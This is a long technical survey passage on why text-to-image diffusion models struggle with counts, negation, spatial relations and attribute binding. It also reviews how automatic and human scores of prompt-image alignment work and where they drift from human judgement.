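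### What captions leave out

Captions mostly mention what is in a picture and rarely what is missing, so the word "lamp" usually comes with a picture of a lamp. According to the survey *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), explicit negation appears in about 0.4% of captions in COCO, and in 0.6% and 2.5% of captions in two large web collections. Fewer than 2% of samples involve more than five of something, and fewer than 5% combine several spatial relations.

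Kamath and colleagues' results support the link between rarity and failure. They tested a version of CLIP whose text network was first trained on ordinary text, where negation is more common than in captions. It beat the smaller standard CLIP model by 29 points on negated captions and by 16 points on captions without negations or counts.

Models also have trouble with objects that are rare in their training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares how often a concept appears in training data with how well CLIP models and image generators handle it. Performance rises roughly with the logarithm of frequency. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of an animal improves a model by some amount, getting the same improvement again takes about 100,000 pictures in total. This is a correlation across many concepts and doesn't predict how a particular prompt will turn out.

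Combinations can be rare even when their parts are common. RareBench tests such combinations, for example an animal with an attribute it never has in life. In *ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026), Stable Diffusion 1.5 averages 33.9 out of 100 on RareBench and Stable Diffusion 3 averages 61.5, as judged by a language model. Lee and colleagues then changed the prompt during generation, for example moving from "a hairy animal" towards "a hairy frog", and adjusted the model's internal text signals. This raised Stable Diffusion 3's average to 83.1 without retraining, which suggests the model could already draw many of these combinations but didn't do so reliably from the plain prompt.

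### Crowding and leakage in attention

Attention does not reserve a word for one object, and an irrelevant word's share of the attention in a region is never zero, though it can be small. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) calls the result leakage, where features "routinely bleed" between things that the prompt keeps apart. With "a miniature red sheep driving a white car", for example, the regions that will become the car may draw partly on "red". The text vectors can add to the problem, because the vector that marks the end of the prompt gathers attributes from the whole sentence.

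Naming more objects in a prompt can also make a model omit some of them. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, asked FLUX.1-dev for two to six different objects. The table compares the share of successful images with the share expected if each object had an independent 90% chance of appearing, the rate implied by the two-object result. The last column shows results with a correction Baek and colleagues devised.

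| Objects requested | FLUX.1-dev | Expected if independent | With correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 81% | 81% | 92% |
| 3 | 63% | 73% | 71% |
| 4 | 44% | 66% | 64% |
| 5 | 29% | 59% | 40% |
| 6 | 18% | 53% | 40% |

With six objects, the success rate is about a third of what it would be if each object succeeded or failed independently. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium shows the same pattern, falling from 82% to 24%. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, since each object is usually smaller when there are six than when there are two, and an automatic detector can miss small objects. But the gap is large enough that the objects probably interfere with one another.

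In these generators, text tokens also attend to the image, so a word's vector changes as the picture develops. Baek and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from these vectors whether an object would appear in the finished image, for example using the vectors for "car" to predict whether it would contain a car. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads. The classifier for the best head was right 91% of the time, and those for 300 of the 1,368 heads were right more than 80% of the time. While the picture is still forming, the network already contains a detectable signal that an object is missing, but it often fails to add the object.

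The correction amplifies this signal. Baek and colleagues measured how a word's key vectors differ on average when its object is omitted rather than present, then pushed the key vectors of the requested objects in the "omitted" direction during the early steps. The improvement in the table shows that these vectors affect whether an object appears, but not that the network normally uses the signal to detect omissions. The push may instead make image regions draw more on the word.

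### A loss that barely notices small details

The denoising loss averages the squared error over the whole picture, so ignoring a word that describes a small object raises it only slightly. Suppose a white pigeon covers 1% of a picture, and ignoring the word "white" doubles the error there. If the error is otherwise evenly spread, the average rises by just 1%. The increase is even smaller at low noise levels, where the network can infer the pigeon's colour from the noisy picture without the caption. The word matters most when noise hides the pigeon, but the prediction is then uncertain even with the word.

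*ORCA* (Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that the denoising loss doesn't directly reward a network for connecting the structure of a sentence to the structure of a picture. To supply that reward, the paper adds a second training loss, which compares part of the generator's internal state with features that a separate vision network extracts from the clean picture. The difference between the prompt's T5 and CLIP vectors determines which part is compared.

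With the extra loss, a model with 458 million parameters reached a GenEval score of 0.291 after 200,000 training steps, higher than any of the comparison methods after 400,000. The largest gains were in attribute binding, spatial relations and prompts with several objects. Image quality also improved, so the added loss may work partly by speeding up learning in general. These are small models trained on COCO, and 0.291 is far below the roughly 0.90 that current generators score. Hemmat and colleagues didn't measure how weakly the ordinary loss penalises a missed detail, so that part of the explanation is inferred from the formula.

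The ordinary denoising loss can teach relations under good conditions. Wang, Fan and Pan used no extra loss, and trained their networks on pictures with plain backgrounds and captions that always stated the relation. The networks learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour went with which shape, and finally spatial relations. This suggests that models can learn relations from the denoising loss, but slowly, especially when captions seldom mention them.

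### Starting noise that favours some layouts

The random starting noise affects where objects go, and some layouts suit a prompt better than others. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds and made 480 pictures with each of five seeds. A vision-language model counted the objects. The best seed produced the right number in 41% of its pictures, and the other four in 28% to 32%. For kinds of object not in the first test, the best seed was right in 38% and the worst in 18%.

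Some seeds may match prompts better because of the layouts they tend to produce. One seed tended to place objects side by side with plenty of space, and 14 of its 16 pictures of two objects were correct. Another squeezed them into small areas, and only 3 of 16 were correct. Some seeds tend to produce a two-by-two grid, which suits pictures of four objects.

Choosing good seeds improves counting only a little. Li and colleagues tested 100 seeds and kept the best three for each number of objects. Average accuracy rose from 37.5% to 43.0%, and nearly all of the gain was on prompts for three or four objects. For five, accuracy fell from 23% to 22%. So unlucky noise explains some counting failures, but most remain even with the best seeds.

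Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Projection*, attribute the problem to a mismatch between training and generation. During training, the network receives each caption only with noisy versions of matching pictures, but during generation it receives a prompt with noise drawn independently of the prompt. They argue that each prompt has its own region of suitable noise, and that random noise often falls outside it.

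The argument is plausible but needs qualifying. Training noise is also random, so it doesn't depend on the caption, but the noisy picture does because it usually contains traces of the original image. A mismatch can therefore arise if the network has learned to use those traces and then responds to chance patterns in pure noise that resemble them. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that starting noise carries information about brightness, which fits this version.

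Tong and colleagues address the problem with a small network, the noise projector, that adjusts the starting noise to suit the prompt. A vision-language model first scores how well images from known seeds show each important word. A smaller model learns to predict these scores from the noise and the word. The projector then learns to raise the predicted score while keeping the noise close to its usual distribution. The image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, stays unchanged.

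For five difficult prompts with new seeds, the average alignment score rose from 69.5 to 70.6 on a scale from 0 to 99. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 30, so with 750 images per method, each average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, as large as the gain. A seed-by-seed comparison could be more precise. For another five prompts, the score rose from 70.8 to 71.5. The projector also made the images less varied. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that each prompt has a narrower region of suitable noise, but training a projector to favour high-scoring layouts would reduce variety even if their explanation were wrong.

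### Early decisions that later steps rarely undo

The noise matters so much partly because the layout forms early. Baek and colleagues estimated the final picture from FLUX.1-dev's intermediate images and checked whether each requested object was there. Midway through the process, these checks agreed with the finished image 96.5% of the time, and in the late steps they always agreed. An object missing halfway through will therefore almost certainly be missing at the end.

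Wang, Fan and Pan found how a model can set a shape's position before anything is visible. In the version of their model with arbitrary word vectors, one attention head responds to the relation word at the first step, when the image is pure noise. For "above", it marks positions in the image with a gradient that is strongest at the top. For "below and to the right", it sums the gradients for "below" and "right". Another head then uses these marks to place the requested shape, mostly between steps 4 and 8 of 14.

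Switching off the relation head's response to the relation word cut accuracy on spatial relations from 67% to 33%. Correct shapes fell from 90% to 76% when the shape head's response to the shape word was switched off. The relation word affects the image mainly at the start of generation, so if its signal is weak then, sharpening the details later won't move a misplaced square.

### Is attention the wrong tool?

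Vatsa and colleagues argue that many of these failures have a deeper cause in how attention works. Attention uses continuous weights and processes all parts of the picture in parallel. It has no mechanism for counting objects one by one and no explicit way to represent absence. They therefore think that current remedies and larger models can't close the gap, and that reliable counting, negation and spatial relations will require new architectures, perhaps with explicit symbolic components.

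Their main evidence is that models do especially badly when a prompt combines several requirements. They measure this with a ratio:

> *ρ* = P(all requirements met) / [P(count correct) × P(relation correct) × P(negation correct)]

If the requirements don't affect one another, *ρ* is 1. A lower value means they interfere. In their hypothetical example, a model meets each of three requirements 70% of the time. If the requirements were independent, it would meet all three 34% of the time, but a *ρ* of 0.58 reduces this to 20%. Baek and colleagues' results show real interference, though between objects rather than kinds of requirement. The equivalent ratio for FLUX.1-dev with six objects is about 0.34.

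Interference is real, but that doesn't prove attention causes it. Vatsa and colleagues' own figures show that training captions rarely contain negations or high counts, and even more rarely both. A network of any design would have trouble learning from so few examples. Attributing the failures to the architecture would require showing that they persist when the data are good. For spatial relations, Wang, Fan and Pan's experiment suggests that they don't. With enough clear examples, a small attention-based network learned eight discrete relations, and the researchers could identify the attention heads responsible.

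Vatsa and colleagues also point out that satisfying a set of spatial constraints is NP-complete in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This explains little about failures on ordinary prompts, because models fail even at requests as small as three apples to the left of a vase, which a simple program could solve by trial and error.

Their claim that counting errors grow faster than the number of objects doesn't fit all the data either. In Li and colleagues' test of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of wrong images was 25% for two objects, 57% for three, 71% for four, 77% for five and 83% for six. The share rises quickly at first and then levels off, as it must when it approaches 100%.

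Progress since 2022 is even harder to reconcile with a fixed limit. In Hayes and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 3.5 was far better at colour binding than Stable Diffusion XL, though both models rely on attention. DALL-E 3 handled simple relations much better than DALL-E 2, and the latest commercial systems get most simple negations right. The commercial results are weaker evidence about attention, because the companies disclose little about their systems and may rewrite prompts automatically.

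Some of the remaining failures also shrink without any change to the generator's weights. Baek and colleagues' correction more than doubled the success rate with six objects, and Lee and colleagues' changes raised Stable Diffusion 3's score on rare combinations by more than 20 points. An architecture that couldn't represent these scenes wouldn't draw them after such small adjustments, so at least part of the problem in these cases is getting the model to use abilities it already has.

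The evidence better supports what Vatsa and colleagues say about combined requirements. Even with the correction, FLUX.1-dev still fails 60% of prompts for six objects. DALL-E 3 struggled to combine two relations, and even the best image models usually fail GenOlympiad's prompts for exact quantities. Attention may handle a few requirements well but become unreliable as their number grows, whatever the training data.

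The available experiments can't settle whether the architecture causes these failures. Wang, Fan and Pan's pictures contained two objects, three shapes and two colours, with no counts or negations. A better test would train an attention-based generator on many accurate captions that combine counts, relations and negations, then test it on combinations it hadn't seen. If it still failed far more often than expected from its success rate on each requirement separately, the case against the architecture would be much stronger.

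## How is the match scored, and can the scores be trusted?

Every success rate so far depends on a judge, the person or model that decides whether an image satisfies its prompt. If the judge can't count bicycles reliably, a study of counting measures the judge's errors along with the generator's. Researchers have devised many automatic scores to replace slow and expensive human labels, and checked them against human judgments with mixed results.

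The prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", for example, has seven atoms: "four", "white", "bicycles", "in front of", "three", "plastic" and "cows". Suppose a generator draws five white bicycles and gets everything else right.

### Labels and votes from people

The most direct method is to show people the prompt and the image and ask whether they match. Several people usually label each image, and researchers take the majority answer, which should be "no" for the five bicycles. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) also asked annotators whether the objects were well formed, so that complaints about quality wouldn't affect the answer about the match. For longer prompts they used a checklist with one entry per atom, on which the bicycle example would score six out of seven.

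Other studies show two images for the same prompt and ask which fits better. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, summarise such votes by counting each tie as half a win:

> preference = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / all votes

A result of 50% means no preference. These votes compare two images but don't show whether either one matches the prompt. A picture with five bicycles will probably beat one with nine, though both counts are wrong.

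### CLIPScore

The CLIP score, or CLIPScore, is based on the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text:

> CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image vector, text vector), 0)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the score to grade captions for existing photographs, and other researchers later used it to grade generated images. The cosines observed in that paper ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1, without changing which image scores higher. Some papers seem to leave the factor out, which would explain CLIP scores of around 0.3.

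The score takes very little compute. Hessel and colleagues' program handled about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. The score also detects many wrong nouns. In their tests, a correct caption scored higher than one with a single noun swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", 87% of the time. But CLIP's text encoder largely ignores word order, so "three white bicycles in front of four plastic cows" would probably score about the same as the original prompt. A single number also doesn't show which part of the prompt went wrong.

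### GenEval's object detector

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, replaced the overall similarity with specific checks. Their 553 prompts come from templates and cover six tasks: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with different colours. The program scores each image as follows:

1. An object detector called Mask2Former, trained on the photographs in COCO, outlines each object it recognises and gives a confidence. The program keeps objects above 0.3. For counting it raises the threshold to 0.9, because the detector tends to find too many copies.
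2. The program checks that the requested objects are present and, for counting prompts, that their number is right.
3. For positions, it compares the centres of the two objects' boxes and requires a minimum distance between them.
4. For colours, it crops the image to each object and paints the background grey. CLIP then picks the best description from a list such as "a photo of a purple bicycle" and "a photo of a white bicycle".
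5. An image passes only if every check succeeds. The program averages the passes within each task and then across the six tasks.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the results with human labels for 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between pairs of annotators. CLIPScore agreed 80% of the time, even with the best pass mark for each task. CLIPScore was slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours but 22 percentage points worse on counting. GenEval had known problems with overlapping objects of the same kind, clip art, and objects with holes, which confused the colour check.

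T2I-CompBench, another popular test, scores different kinds of request with different tools, whose errors may differ. According to *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), a question-answering model checks attributes with separate questions, a detector called UniDet checks positions and counts, and a multimodal language model handles other relations and complex prompts. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (2024) lists 300 validation prompts each for colour, shape, texture and number.

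### Questions for a vision-language model

A detector recognises only the categories in its training data. *TIFA* (2023) describes a more flexible method, in which a language model turns the prompt into questions with expected answers, such as "How many bicycles are there?" with the answer "four". A vision-language model then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones. The paper came with 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions.

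The questions can overlap, and a model may get credit for the colour of something that isn't there. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023), or DSG, uses only yes-or-no questions that don't overlap, and links each one to any it depends on. "Are the bicycles white?" depends on "Are there bicycles?" and counts as satisfied only if the answer to both is yes.

Both methods fail if the language model writes bad questions. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) gave DSG the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". One of the questions it produced was "is the someone happy?", which could refer to either person. Negation causes a worse error in an example from *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For "A bridge with no cars on it", DSG produced a question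 about whether there were cars. It scored all four images 0.25, although annotators who rated the match directly gave them perfect or nearly perfect marks.

Lin and colleagues avoid writing questions altogether. Their VQAScore puts the whole prompt into one fixed question and reads off the probability that the model's answer is "Yes":

> VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

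Lin and colleagues tested VQAScore on Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions made of the same words in different orders. CLIPScore matched both images and both captions correctly in 7.8% of items, below the 16.7% expected from guessing, while people scored 85.5%. Lin and colleagues report that VQAScore did two to five times as well as baselines such as CLIPScore. However, neither score shows which part of the prompt the image got wrong.

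### Soft-TIFA and the two averages

Kamath and colleagues combined the two ideas in Soft-TIFA. It asks one question per atom, as TIFA is meant to, but records the probability of the correct answer, as VQAScore does. The questions come from the same templates as the prompts, so none are missing or garbled. For a prompt with *N* atoms and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, there are two versions:

> arithmetic mean (AM) = (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *N*
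>
> geometric mean (GM) = (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

They use the arithmetic mean to estimate how many atoms are right and the geometric mean to estimate how many whole prompts are right. In both cases the final score is an ordinary average over all prompts.

For the picture with five bicycles, suppose the vision-language model gives "four" a probability of 0.10 and the correct answers to the other six questions 0.98 each. The methods then give very different results:

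| Method | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All atoms must be right | one failure | 0 |
| Share of correct answers | 6 / 7 | 0.86 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | (6 × 0.98 + 0.10) / 7 | 0.85 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | (0.98⁶ × 0.10)^(1/7) | 0.71 |
| Product of the probabilities | 0.98⁶ × 0.10 | 0.09 |

An arithmetic mean of 0.85 could also come from seven atoms at 0.85 each, so it doesn't distinguish one clear mistake from mild doubt about every atom. The geometric mean penalises the low value more, but at 0.71 it still looks like a pass. If the probabilities are accurate and independent, the chance that the whole image is right is their product, 0.09.

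The geometric mean also penalizes a single error less when a prompt has more atoms. With one atom at 0.10 and the rest at 0.98, it is 0.46 for three atoms and 0.78 for ten. It also depends heavily on how confident the scoring model is. Kamath and colleagues give an example with the same prompt and an image from FLUX.1-dev. The scoring model gave both correct counts a probability below one in ten million and the other five answers 0.99, so the arithmetic mean was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

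### How GenEval drifted from human judgement

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues checked whether GenEval's scores still matched human judgments. They used eight models, each generating one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. The six models that support prompt rewriting also generated a second set from rewritten prompts. Three people labelled each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations, and all three agreed on 85% of the images. The table shows the results for the original prompts.

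| Model | GenEval score | Human score | Human minus GenEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

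(Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the subtraction because of rounding.) GenEval's scores were close to human judgement for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's original Nano Banana. GenEval also scored Gemini six points below Qwen-Image, while people rated it slightly higher. With rewritten prompts, people passed about 95% or more of the images from each of the four newest models, which leaves the test little room to separate them.

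Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the detector's training on COCO. Toothbrushes in COCO are mostly in bathrooms or people's hands, and when Bagel correctly drew one above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. Newer generators learn from far more data, including synthetic images, and their pictures look less like COCO photographs. Kamath and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy "benchmark drift".

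Part of the gap would have appeared even if the detector had worked equally well on every model's images. Suppose the detector rejects 10% of correct images and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. A model that is right 42.5% of the time would score 44.0, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A model that is right 93.1% of the time would score only 84.5, because it produces far more correct images to reject than incorrect ones to accept. At these illustrative rates, these errors alone would account for about half of Gemini's gap.

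But fixed errors can't explain why GenEval's score is 11.0 points below the human score for Qwen-Image and 17.7 points below it for Gemini, when people gave the two models almost the same score. Something about the images themselves must matter too, as the drift account predicts. Whatever the cause, GenEval underestimates good models by different amounts.

A smaller audit points the same way. Mun and colleagues took the 227 images that GenEval had rejected from their own system, EPIC, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 check them again. It accepted 190, or 84%:

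| Type of prompt | Rejected by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two objects with different colours | 90 | 75 |
| One colour | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| One object | 3 | 3 |

The 84% applies only to images that GenEval rejected, the only ones Mun and colleagues audited. The rejection rates imply about 2,200 images in all, including those GenEval accepted. If GPT-5.5 was right every time and all of GenEval's acceptances were correct, EPIC's score would rise from 90% to about 98%. But GPT-5.5 may be too lenient, and no human checked its answers.

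Papers still report GenEval scores as a main result. *RAISE* (2026), which came out a few months after Kamath and colleagues' audit, reports an overall score of 0.94 as the state of the art. At that level, a model may score higher because its images suit the detector better, without any improvement that people would notice.

### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 to be harder while still testing basic abilities. It has 800 prompts, 100 at each length from three to ten atoms. The templates combine 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), nine relations, and counts from two to seven. Half of the objects are COCO categories. The combinations are random, so many are odd, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo".

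Human annotators checked 400 images for each model and prompt type, with one annotator per image. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the highest share of entirely correct images, at 35.8%, and got 85.3% of individual atoms right. With the original prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image led with 31.0% of images entirely correct, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 2.5%.

The difficulty varies greatly by skill. The table gives the share of atoms that people marked correct:

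| Skill | FLUX.1-dev | Bagel | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 88% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Attributes | 68% | 76% | 86% | 91% |
| Counts | 56% | 56% | 70% | 70% |
| Positions | 37% | 51% | 60% | 70% |
| Actions ("chasing", "playing with", "jumping over") | 44% | 58% | 71% | 87% |

Objects are close to solved for the best two models, but counts and positions are not.

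Because every prompt has a known number of atoms, GenEval 2 also shows how failures add up. Gemini got 84.4% of atoms right with the original prompts. If every atom had that chance independently, the share of fully correct images would follow the right-hand column:

| Atoms in the prompt | Gemini, fully correct | Expected if independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 58% | 60% |
| 4 | 58% | 51% |
| 5 | 42% | 43% |
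| 6 | 36% | 36% |
| 7 | 18% | 31% |
| 8 | 20% | 26% |
| 9 | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 4% | 18% |

The simple formula works well for prompts with up to six atoms. Beyond that, Gemini does worse than the formula predicts. With 50 images per row, a single row is imprecise, but Gemini falls short in all four rows with the longest prompts. The atoms may interfere with one another, or longer prompts may contain a larger share of counts and relations, which are harder.

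### Do the automatic scores agree with people?

Kamath and colleagues used their human labels to compare the question-based scores. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a correct image gets a higher score than an incorrect one when both are picked at random. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results with three vision-language models answering the questions:

| Model answering | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, AM | Soft-TIFA, GM |
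| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.6 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 89.8 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 90.6 |

The geometric mean with Qwen3-VL did best, but the choice of model matters about as much as the choice of formula. VQAScore gained more than five points from a newer Qwen model. It also drifted, since each Qwen model's scores agreed less with human judgments on images from generators released after that model. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because a question about one atom is easier to answer for unfamiliar kinds of images.

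Soft-TIFA had an advantage in this comparison because its questions came from the same templates as the prompts. For ordinary prompts, a person or a language model has to write the questions, which can introduce the same errors that affect TIFA and DSG.

A high AUROC shows that correct images tend to score higher than incorrect ones, but the score can't be read as the percentage of images that are correct. The geometric mean gave Gemini 44.6, while people found 31.0% of its images fully correct. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the figures were 5.2 and 2.5%. The arithmetic mean was closer to the share of atoms that people judged correct for the better models (82.8 against 84.4% for Gemini), but too high for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (40.8 against 33.7%).

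The automatic answers differed sharply from people's only on actions. Averaged over the four newest generators, people accepted 65% of action atoms, while the Soft-TIFA score for them was 31.4. Anyone relying on Soft-TIFA alone would conclude that these models are far worse at depicting actions such as chasing than people judge them to be.

### Why CLIPScore sometimes wins

In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers usually tested a new score on images they had chosen themselves, against ratings that combined how well an image matched its prompt with how much raters liked it. They instead built 165 sets of images, each for a single prompt, with a known number of errors in every image. For the prompt "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", an image with the tree and lights but no bear has one error. A good score should fall as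 the number of errors rises.

Saxon and colleagues rated each metric by the rank correlation between its scores and the number of errors in the images, reversed so that higher is better and 100 is perfect. CLIPScore averaged 71.4, compared with 77.9 for TIFA and 79.6 for DSG when GPT-4V answered the questions. The results were closer on mistakes that generators had made naturally, with 69.3 for CLIPScore, 69.5 for TIFA and 73.0 for DSG. CLIPScore also separated adjacent groups of images more clearly than DSG did, and needed roughly a millionth of the computing. The researchers concluded that CLIPScore was often good enough.

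This result is compatible with CLIPScore's failure on Winoground because the two tests measure different abilities. Winoground requires sensitivity to word order, while many of the errors in Saxon and colleagues' images are missing objects or wrong attributes, which CLIP can often detect. They also compared only images for the same prompt, so CLIPScore might rank those images correctly and still give unreliable scores across different prompts.

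Wiles and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They collected over 100,000 annotations for images from four generators. The table covers the prompts they drew from existing collections. The first column shows each score's rank correlation with human ratings across all images and prompts, where 1 is perfect. The second shows how often the score predicts which of two images people prefer for the same prompt.

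| Score (models behind it) | Correlation with ratings | Correct side-by-side choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore (CLIP) | 0.16 | 54% |
| TIFA (PaLM 2 and PaLI) | 0.34 | 42% |
| DSG (PaLM 2 and PaLI) | 0.47 | 50% |
| Gecko (PaLM 2 and PaLI) | 0.55 | 62% |
| VQAScore (Gemini Flash) | 0.54 | 73% |
| Gecko (Gemini Flash) | 0.58 | 72% |

CLIPScore is by far the worst at rating images across prompts, but it beats TIFA and DSG at choosing between two images. One likely reason is that scores based on a handful of yes-or-no answers often tie. Wiles and colleagues' own score, Gecko, improves on TIFA by having the language model write a question for every visible element of the prompt, accounting for the answering model's uncertainty, and discarding questions that don't follow from the prompt, which helped most.

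VQAScore leads CLIPScore by much more here than the question-based scores did in Saxon and colleagues' test. VQAScore used a later and stronger model, so CLIPScore compared well in 2024 partly because the vision-language models of the time were weaker. CLIPScore is still useful where speed matters and the likely errors are missing objects.

Some newer evaluators are trained specifically to score the match. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on 250,000 assessments by a much larger one, Qwen3-VL-235B, without any human ratings. The paper reports that, across 11 benchmarks, the small models agree with people better overall than earlier evaluators did. They write their own questions and also check for distorted objects, which a score of the match alone can miss. They probably also miss some of the same errors as the large model. Other evaluators, such as ImageReward,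 are trained on people's preferences.

### When people disagree

Human labels aren't a fixed standard either. Wiles and colleagues had people judge the same images in four ways: a rating from 1 to 5, marks on the individual words of the prompt, answers to DSG-style questions, and side-by-side choices. The format changed which model came out ahead. For prompts from existing collections, they compared Google's Imagen with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model:

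| Format | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks on words | 0.74 | 0.86 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Rating (rescaled to 0–1) | 0.60 | 0.67 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Answers to questions | 0.84 | 0.76 | Imagen |
| Side-by-side choice | – | – | Imagen |

All four differences were statistically significant. On a second set of prompts, written to test particular skills, all four formats favoured Imagen. A study that used only one set of prompts and one format could therefore have reached either conclusion with apparent confidence.

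Wiles and colleagues trace many of the conflicts to prompts that are hard to judge. To judge an image for "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf", annotators need to know what the Scottish soft drink looks like, and people differ on what makes a sculpture "futuristic". When the researchers kept only the prompts on which annotators mostly agreed, the formats' results conflicted less. This filtering makes the comparison more stable but may remove some requests that matter to users.

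The detailed formats, in which raters mark words or answer questions, generally gave the most consistent labels. Side-by-side choices were less consistent, with agreement below 0.5 in half of the comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels from the other formats predicted the side-by-side choice for an individual pair only about 70% of the time.

A clear gain in automatic scores may also matter little to people. EPIC checks each image against the prompt, then edits it or tries again. On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, it raised a Soft-TIFA-style geometric mean from 65.3 to 77.6. But when volunteers compared its images with those from plain generation, the preference for EPIC on matching the prompt was only 54.1%, which was not significant after Mun and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The score covered only requirements that can be checked one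 by one, while the volunteers judged the whole prompt. Small corrections may not have mattered much to them, or both images may often have looked good enough.

### What a careful evaluation requires

Automatic scores need a fresh human check on the models under comparison. GenEval's good agreement with people in 2023 didn't carry over to the generators of 2025, and a vision-language model can drift in the same way. The check needn't cover every image. If people label a random sample of both accepted and rejected images, they can estimate *r*, the share of correct images that the judge rejects, and *a*, the share of incorrect images that it accepts. The true success rate is then approximately:

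> corrected rate = (reported rate − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*)

If both error rates are 10%, a reported score of 84.5% corrects to 93.1%. Researchers have to estimate the rates separately for each generator, because the gaps for Gemini and Qwen-Image were so different. A sample of rejections alone, as in the EPIC audit, isn't enough to estimate either rate.

The results should include both the share of correct atoms and the share of fully correct images, broken down by skill and prompt length. Qwen-Image's scores of 85.3% and 35.8% on GenEval 2 come from the same images, and either score alone would mislead. A geometric mean should be labeled as such, because readers will take "prompt-level accuracy" to mean the share of fully correct images.

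Sample size matters more now that good models differ by so little. On 553 images, a model with a true success rate of 90% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Kamath and colleagues note that papers often report GenEval gains of 2 to 3 points, which chance alone could produce at that sample size. Generating several images per prompt helps, but less than generating the same number of images from new prompts, because images for one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Comparing two models prompt by prompt also reduces the error.

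Researchers should also name the exact judge and keep it fixed. Kamath and colleagues recommend open vision-language models because a company can change or withdraw a closed one, such as GPT-4o, and make old results impossible to reproduce. The judge should differ from any model that helped choose or correct the images. EPIC and the version of RAISE that Mun and colleagues tested both use Qwen3-VL-32B during generation, and the same model supplied Soft-TIFA's answers in at least some of their tests. If Qwen3-VL-32B makes the same mistake in both roles, an image that doesn't match its prompt can be scored as a match.

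## How much do better captions and text encoders help?

Many training captions come from alt-text, the short descriptions that websites attach to their images. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a bathtub whose alt-text was a plumbing shop's advertisement. Even accurate alt-text usually names the main subject but omits the background, the number and position of objects, and any visible lettering, and a generator can't learn what "to the left of" means from captions that never mention position.

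The usual remedy is recaptioning, in which a captioning model writes a more detailed description of every training image. Developers then train the generator on the new captions, usually mixed with some of the old ones.

### DALL-E 3's captions

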